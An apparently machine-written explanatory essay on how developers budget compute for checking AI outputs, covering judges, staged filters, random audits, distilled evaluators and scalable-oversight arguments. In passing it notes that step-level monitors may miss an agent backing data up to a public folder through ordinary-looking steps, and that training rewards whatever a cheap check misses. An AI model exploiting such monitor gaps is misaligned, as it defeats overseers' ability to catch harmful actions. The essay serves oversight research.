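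A judge also usually evaluates one output that the policy has already chosen, so S is fixed at 1. Sampling more solutions and taking a vote then helps little with a code change or a proof, because two correct answers rarely match. *NOVA* (2026) makes the related point that, for AI systems that search for discoveries, there is no universal formula for splitting compute between generation and verification without a model of how likely each candidate is to be valid.

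An objective closer to assurance comes from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They consider a model that produces many candidate solutions to research problems, few of them valid, which experts must review. The judge should reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping its false alarm rate under a fixed cap. Let s be the share of candidates that are valid, f the false acceptance rate and e the false alarm rate. The number of candidates that experts review for each valid one they receive is

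1 + (1 − s)f / (s(1 − e))

On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, majority-style voting by gpt-oss-120B rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions when wrongful rejections of valid ones were capped at 5%. Nie and colleagues' method, in which the model proposes specific errors and then validates each one separately, rejected 70.4%, or 89.6% after they trained the validator. If one candidate in a hundred were valid, experts would review about 65 candidates for each valid one with voting, 32 with their method and 12 with the trained validator.

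Adding more votes eventually brought little improvement, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge objects. Searching separate parts of the solution for errors changes what the judge looks at. Across the benchmarks, this search cut expert reviews of invalid work by 46% on average compared with voting, and by 57% with the trained validator. However, Nie and colleagues used the known labels to choose the rejection thresholds. A developer with new problems would have to estimate the thresholds from a sample and would probably do somewhat worse.

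Their objective suits discovery, where the main worry is losing a rare valid proof. For an agent that can delete a database, a developer would do better to cap the false acceptance rate and then try to reduce false alarms.

### A budget for one answer

The formula S(1 + λV) counts only the tokens that the model writes. A judge also has to read the policy's work, so its cost is better described by

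1 + (ρ + λ)V

for a single solution, where ρ is the price of reading a token relative to writing one. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. For both, ρ is one fifth.

At these prices, a policy that writes 50,000 tokens costs $2.00, excluding its prompt. A judge that reads all 50,000 adds $0.40, plus the cost of any tokens it writes.

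| What the judge does | Added cost | Relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads once, writes 5,000 tokens | $0.60 | 30% |
| Reads once, writes 50,000 tokens (a matched pass) | $2.40 | 120% |
| Sixteen matched passes | $38.40 | 19.2 times |
| Sixteen matched passes with cached reading | $32.65 | 16.3 times |

The last row relies on *prompt caching*, which stores text a model has already processed so that later calls can reuse it. For Fable 5.2, storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal reading price, and each reuse costs 2.5% of the normal price. Caching removes about 90% of the reading cost in this example, but reading was only a sixth of the cost of sixteen matched passes, so the total falls by 15%.

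Prices vary between companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $1.50 for reading and $4.50 for writing, so reading costs a third as much as writing. At that ratio, the short check would add 43% and the matched pass 133%. If the judge and the policy are the same model, a general price cut doesn't change these percentages. For example, Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than its predecessor, but that lowers both bills by the same proportion.

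Reading the whole record of a long agent run can cost much less than producing it. The agent that moved a customer database took 300 steps of 2,000 tokens each. If its scaffold never shortens the history, the agent rereads everything so far at each step, which adds up to about 90 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, with full caching and 96,000 tokens of the agent's own writing, the run costs about $28. A judge that reads the 600,000-token record once and writes 5,000 tokens costs $5, or 18% of that. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to give the judge only a summary, though a judge that reads the full record may still not use it well.

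If a policy uses best-of-n and writes 64 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, generation costs $128. Sixteen matched passes over the attempt it submits add only 30% to that, while a matched pass over every attempt would add 120%, as before. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses 64 analyses for each of 64 proofs, far more than one pass per attempt.

### Training and deployment

In reinforcement learning, every attempt that the policy learns from needs a score. If the judge uses r times as much compute as an attempt, a fixed compute budget for running models produces only 1/(1 + r) as many scored attempts as it would if judging took no compute. That is 77% with the short check, 45% with a matched pass and 5% with sixteen matched passes. The overall slowdown is smaller, because updating the weights also takes compute. The Codex reviewer found a large share of serious known issues with a small budget, which favors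 the short check, but training repeatedly rewards whatever that check misses.

After release, a developer can choose which outputs to check. Giving 5% of outputs sixteen matched passes each takes 80% as much compute as giving every output one. This works well if the 5% includes most of the dangerous outputs, for instance because only a few of the agent's actions can do lasting damage. If nobody can tell in advance which outputs are risky, about 95% of the bad ones will go unchecked.

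Human reviewers can catch more misbehaviour by checking selected cases than by checking everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which sending selected cases to people detected about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight at a false alarm rate of 1%. That is one comparison at one setting, but the result is plausible because a fixed number of reviewers have less time for each case if they check everything. *READY or Not* (2026) gives companies that deploy agents a procedure for choosing the cheapest arrangement of agents and human reviewers that meets a reliability target on held-out data.

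In deployment, matching the policy's compute also adds delay. Sixteen passes can run in parallel and finish in about the time of one, but even one matched pass may double the wait for an answer. Providers charge less for results that can wait. OpenAI charges 30% less for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% less with an eight-hour one. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing and doubles them for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. A matched pass with Fable 5.2 therefore costs $1.20 if the result can wait and $4.80 if an agent needs it quickly before running a command. The lower price is only useful for work that someone can still undo, such as a code change that nobody has merged yet.

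### Oversight quality per unit of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that the more central case for scalable oversight is a model whose individual actions people could understand, but only by spending far more time on each than they have. Much of the writing on the subject instead imagines a model whose actions people could not understand however long they tried. On his view, oversight techniques should give better judgements for the same effort, or equally good ones for less.

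On this view, the important quantity is the budget per action. With 1,000 hours of expert time and 100,000 code changes to review, each change gets 36 seconds. An expert who could find a hidden vulnerability in any one change within a day might still miss nearly all of the vulnerabilities at 36 seconds per change. Shlegeris expects that the first AI systems capable of transforming the world won't be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go undetected if the project spent its whole budget checking it, but very plausible that it would go undetected if the check used only the budget for a single action.

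When a commenter asked what it would mean to understand one action by itself, the reply gave the example of a pull request. The reviewer has to know how good the change is and whether it is harmful, but not what the best possible change would be. Even that may require reading the agent's full trajectory.

This seems right for most code review, and it explains why a tenfold difference in cost can matter as much as a new method. It fits less well when the judge lacks information that no realistic budget can recover. If a string was made with a one-way function, giving the judge a year instead of 36 seconds achieves nothing. Shlegeris acknowledges that for sufficiently subtle actions, there is no practical difference between unaffordable and impossible oversight. Another commenter cited debate as an example of both, describing doubly-efficient debate as a purely quantitative problem and obfuscated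 arguments as one that is not purely quantitative.

### Whether an expensively trained agent can compete

If one developer trains with an overseer that costs ten times as much as the policy, and a rival uses a cheap reward function, the rival can train on many more attempts for the same money. In a discussion of informed oversight, a reader asked Christiano why the cost of his overseer would not make the resulting agent uncompetitive.

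Christiano replied that the cost is acceptable if the overseer is needed rarely enough. If it judges a fraction q of attempts, the cost per attempt is

1 + 10q

If evaluating an attempt costs ten times as much as making it, evaluating every attempt (q = 1) multiplies the developer's total cost by 11. Evaluating one attempt in ten doubles the cost, and evaluating one in a hundred raises it by 10%. The policy then has to learn from a few scored attempts and many unscored ones, which Christiano calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning.

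The reader also doubted whether semi-supervised learning would keep up with the standard kind, and questioned what such an agent would have to learn. An agent with a simple reward function can model that function with little compute and use it to compare many possible actions. An agent whose overseer uses a lot of compute has to predict a much more complicated judgement, so it may be able to consider fewer actions and may need cruder rules of thumb.

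Reward modeling offers some reason for optimism about the first doubt, since developers have trained capable systems with human judgements of only a small share of attempts. But the reward model then judges all the other attempts, and may judge some of them wrongly. The second doubt is harder to assess, and probably depends more on how complicated the overseer's standards are than on how much the overseer costs to run.

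A constant factor, such as the one in Christiano's universality proposal, is much easier to sustain than a growing one. If the finished agent can run without its overseer, the developer needs the extra compute only once and can spread it over every later use. An agent that still needs a matched check on each output after release takes 2.2 times as much compute for as long as it runs.

### Cheap filters before expensive checks

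*Staged checking* runs an inexpensive check on everything and a costly one only on what remains uncertain. If the first costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share a of cases goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + a × c₂

Claude Haiku 5.5 can read the 50,000-token answer and write 5,000 tokens about it for less than a cent. If it passes a tenth of the answers to a matched judge, checking costs an average of about $0.25 per answer, or 12% of what the policy cost. Sending every answer to the matched judge would raise that to 120%.

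The second stage cannot recover flawed answers that the first has wrongly cleared, so the matched judge's catch rate is a poor measure of the whole system's. If Haiku sends 70% of the flawed answers to the matched judge, and the matched judge catches 90% of those, the pair catches 63%.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed in selecting among short Python programs. Running every test gives the most accurate selection but is slow. The paper's staged method first discards programs that fail a few tests, then has a small trained model rank the rest. On average, it processed 11.64 times as many programs per second as the full test suite and lost 8.26% of the accuracy.

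The next table gives results for two of the four benchmarks, CodeContests (programming contest problems) and HumanEval. Accuracy is the chance that the program ranked first among 64 is correct. The ranker has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Check | CodeContests accuracy | Programs per second | HumanEval accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% | 64 |
| Ten tests, then majority vote | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% | 651 |
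| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% | 73 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% | 22 |

Most of the benefit came from the tests. On HumanEval, replacing the ranker with a simple vote was faster and more accurate. On CodeContests, where the problems are harder, the ranker added about one point. The staged method lost about 13% of the full suite's accuracy there, noticeably more than the average.

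Orlanski and colleagues also examined why the filter improved the ranker's choices. Programs with syntax errors were already near the bottom of its ranking, so removing them changed little. Programs that failed tests ranked around the middle, and some with small bugs that left the code's overall structure intact ranked near the top. A good first filter therefore catches mistakes that the second judge tends to overlook. This approach requires existing tests, and single-file programs are much simpler than a repository.

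Filters can also run while an agent works. In *StepShield* (2026), simple text-matching rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps with high confidence, and a model judge handled the rest at $0.0003 per step, which cut the cost by 74.2%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an even cheaper first stage, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity. In one study it cites, adding a language model for uncertain cases gave most of the language model's performance at little more than the classifier's cost. Neither kind of filter would necessarily have stopped the backup to the public folder, because each of the two steps looked ordinary.

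Instead of using fixed rules, a developer can train a model to decide how much checking each output gets. For answers to financial questions, *BudgetVerify* (2026) runs several levels of checking on past answers, records which were right and the resources they used, and trains a router on the results. Extra checks aren't always useful, even when the budget allows them. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), gates that skipped some verifier calls reduced the number of calls from 64 to 58 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%.

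### Random audits

Random audits apply the expensive check to only a small share of outputs. Sixteen matched passes on a random 1% of outputs add about 19% to the total cost. Saunders justifies large penalties for rarely caught violations by quoting Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain.

Under Saunders's condition, a 1% audit needs a penalty of more than 99 times the policy's gain if it finds every violation, and more than 199 times if it finds only half. The developer rarely knows the chance of detection exactly, so Saunders suggests using a lower bound, which may make the penalty larger than necessary but never too small to deter.

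An audit with penalties affects only violations that the policy can recognise, so it doesn't directly help with unintentional bugs. The penalties work through training, so they have no effect once the policy's weights are fixed. Audits after release are still useful as measurement. If 300 randomly chosen outputs all pass a reliable audit, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all outputs are bad. This is reassuring when each failure does limited harm, but it is poor protection when a single failure would be a disaster, because the other 99% of outputs were released without an audit.

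### Fewer labels and distilled evaluators

Developers can also spend a training budget on fewer judgements of higher quality. For $2,400, a developer can buy 4,000 of the short checks above, 1,000 matched passes or 62 sets of sixteen passes. Shlegeris thinks buying fewer, better judgements may be the best way to train powerful models if they learn more from each example, and he wants more research on how the trade-off changes with a model's size.

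When a developer estimates how often a policy succeeds, a label that is right with probability a is worth roughly (2a − 1)² of a perfect one, provided that about half of the policy's outputs are good and the label errors are independent. A label that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16 of a perfect label, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.64. The matched pass uses four times as much compute as the short check, so if it raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, the two would give equal value per unit of compute.

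Systematic errors are a reason to prefer fewer, better labels. If the short check always misses the same kind of bug, collecting 4,000 labels from it won't catch that bug, and training won't penalize the policy for producing it. But 62 excellent labels may cover too few kinds of task.

An evaluator with more compute can also produce training data for one with less. To train their verifiers, Singhi and colleagues had GPT-4o check solutions against correct ones, and kept only the analyses that reached the right verdict. They then trained a small model to write similar analyses without seeing the correct solution. It needed up to 16 times less compute to match the performance of a model that was only prompted to verify. Nie and colleagues trained their validator in a similar way, using reference answers to help label errors. In both cases the labelling model's advantage came partly from having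 the answers rather than from compute, so the method needs training problems with known answers.

A distilled evaluator can score solutions without writing out its reasoning. Generating N solutions and checking each one M times takes N(1 + M) long outputs, whereas a model trained to output a score needs only one quick reading of each solution (*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, 2025). With 16 solutions and 16 checks of each, that is 272 long outputs, compared with 16 long outputs and 16 quick readings for the scoring model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' small copy of Weaver, which works this way, kept nearly all of the original's accuracy.

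Orlanski and colleagues' ranker was 8.6 times as fast as the full test suite on average, but on CodeContests its first choice was right 6.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the suite. A quick score cannot replace running the program when the bug is small. A distilled model also reflects the mistakes that were common when its teacher labelled the data. As the policy improves and its mistakes become subtler, the developer has to spend compute running the teacher again, at least on a sample, to check whether the distilled model still agrees with it.
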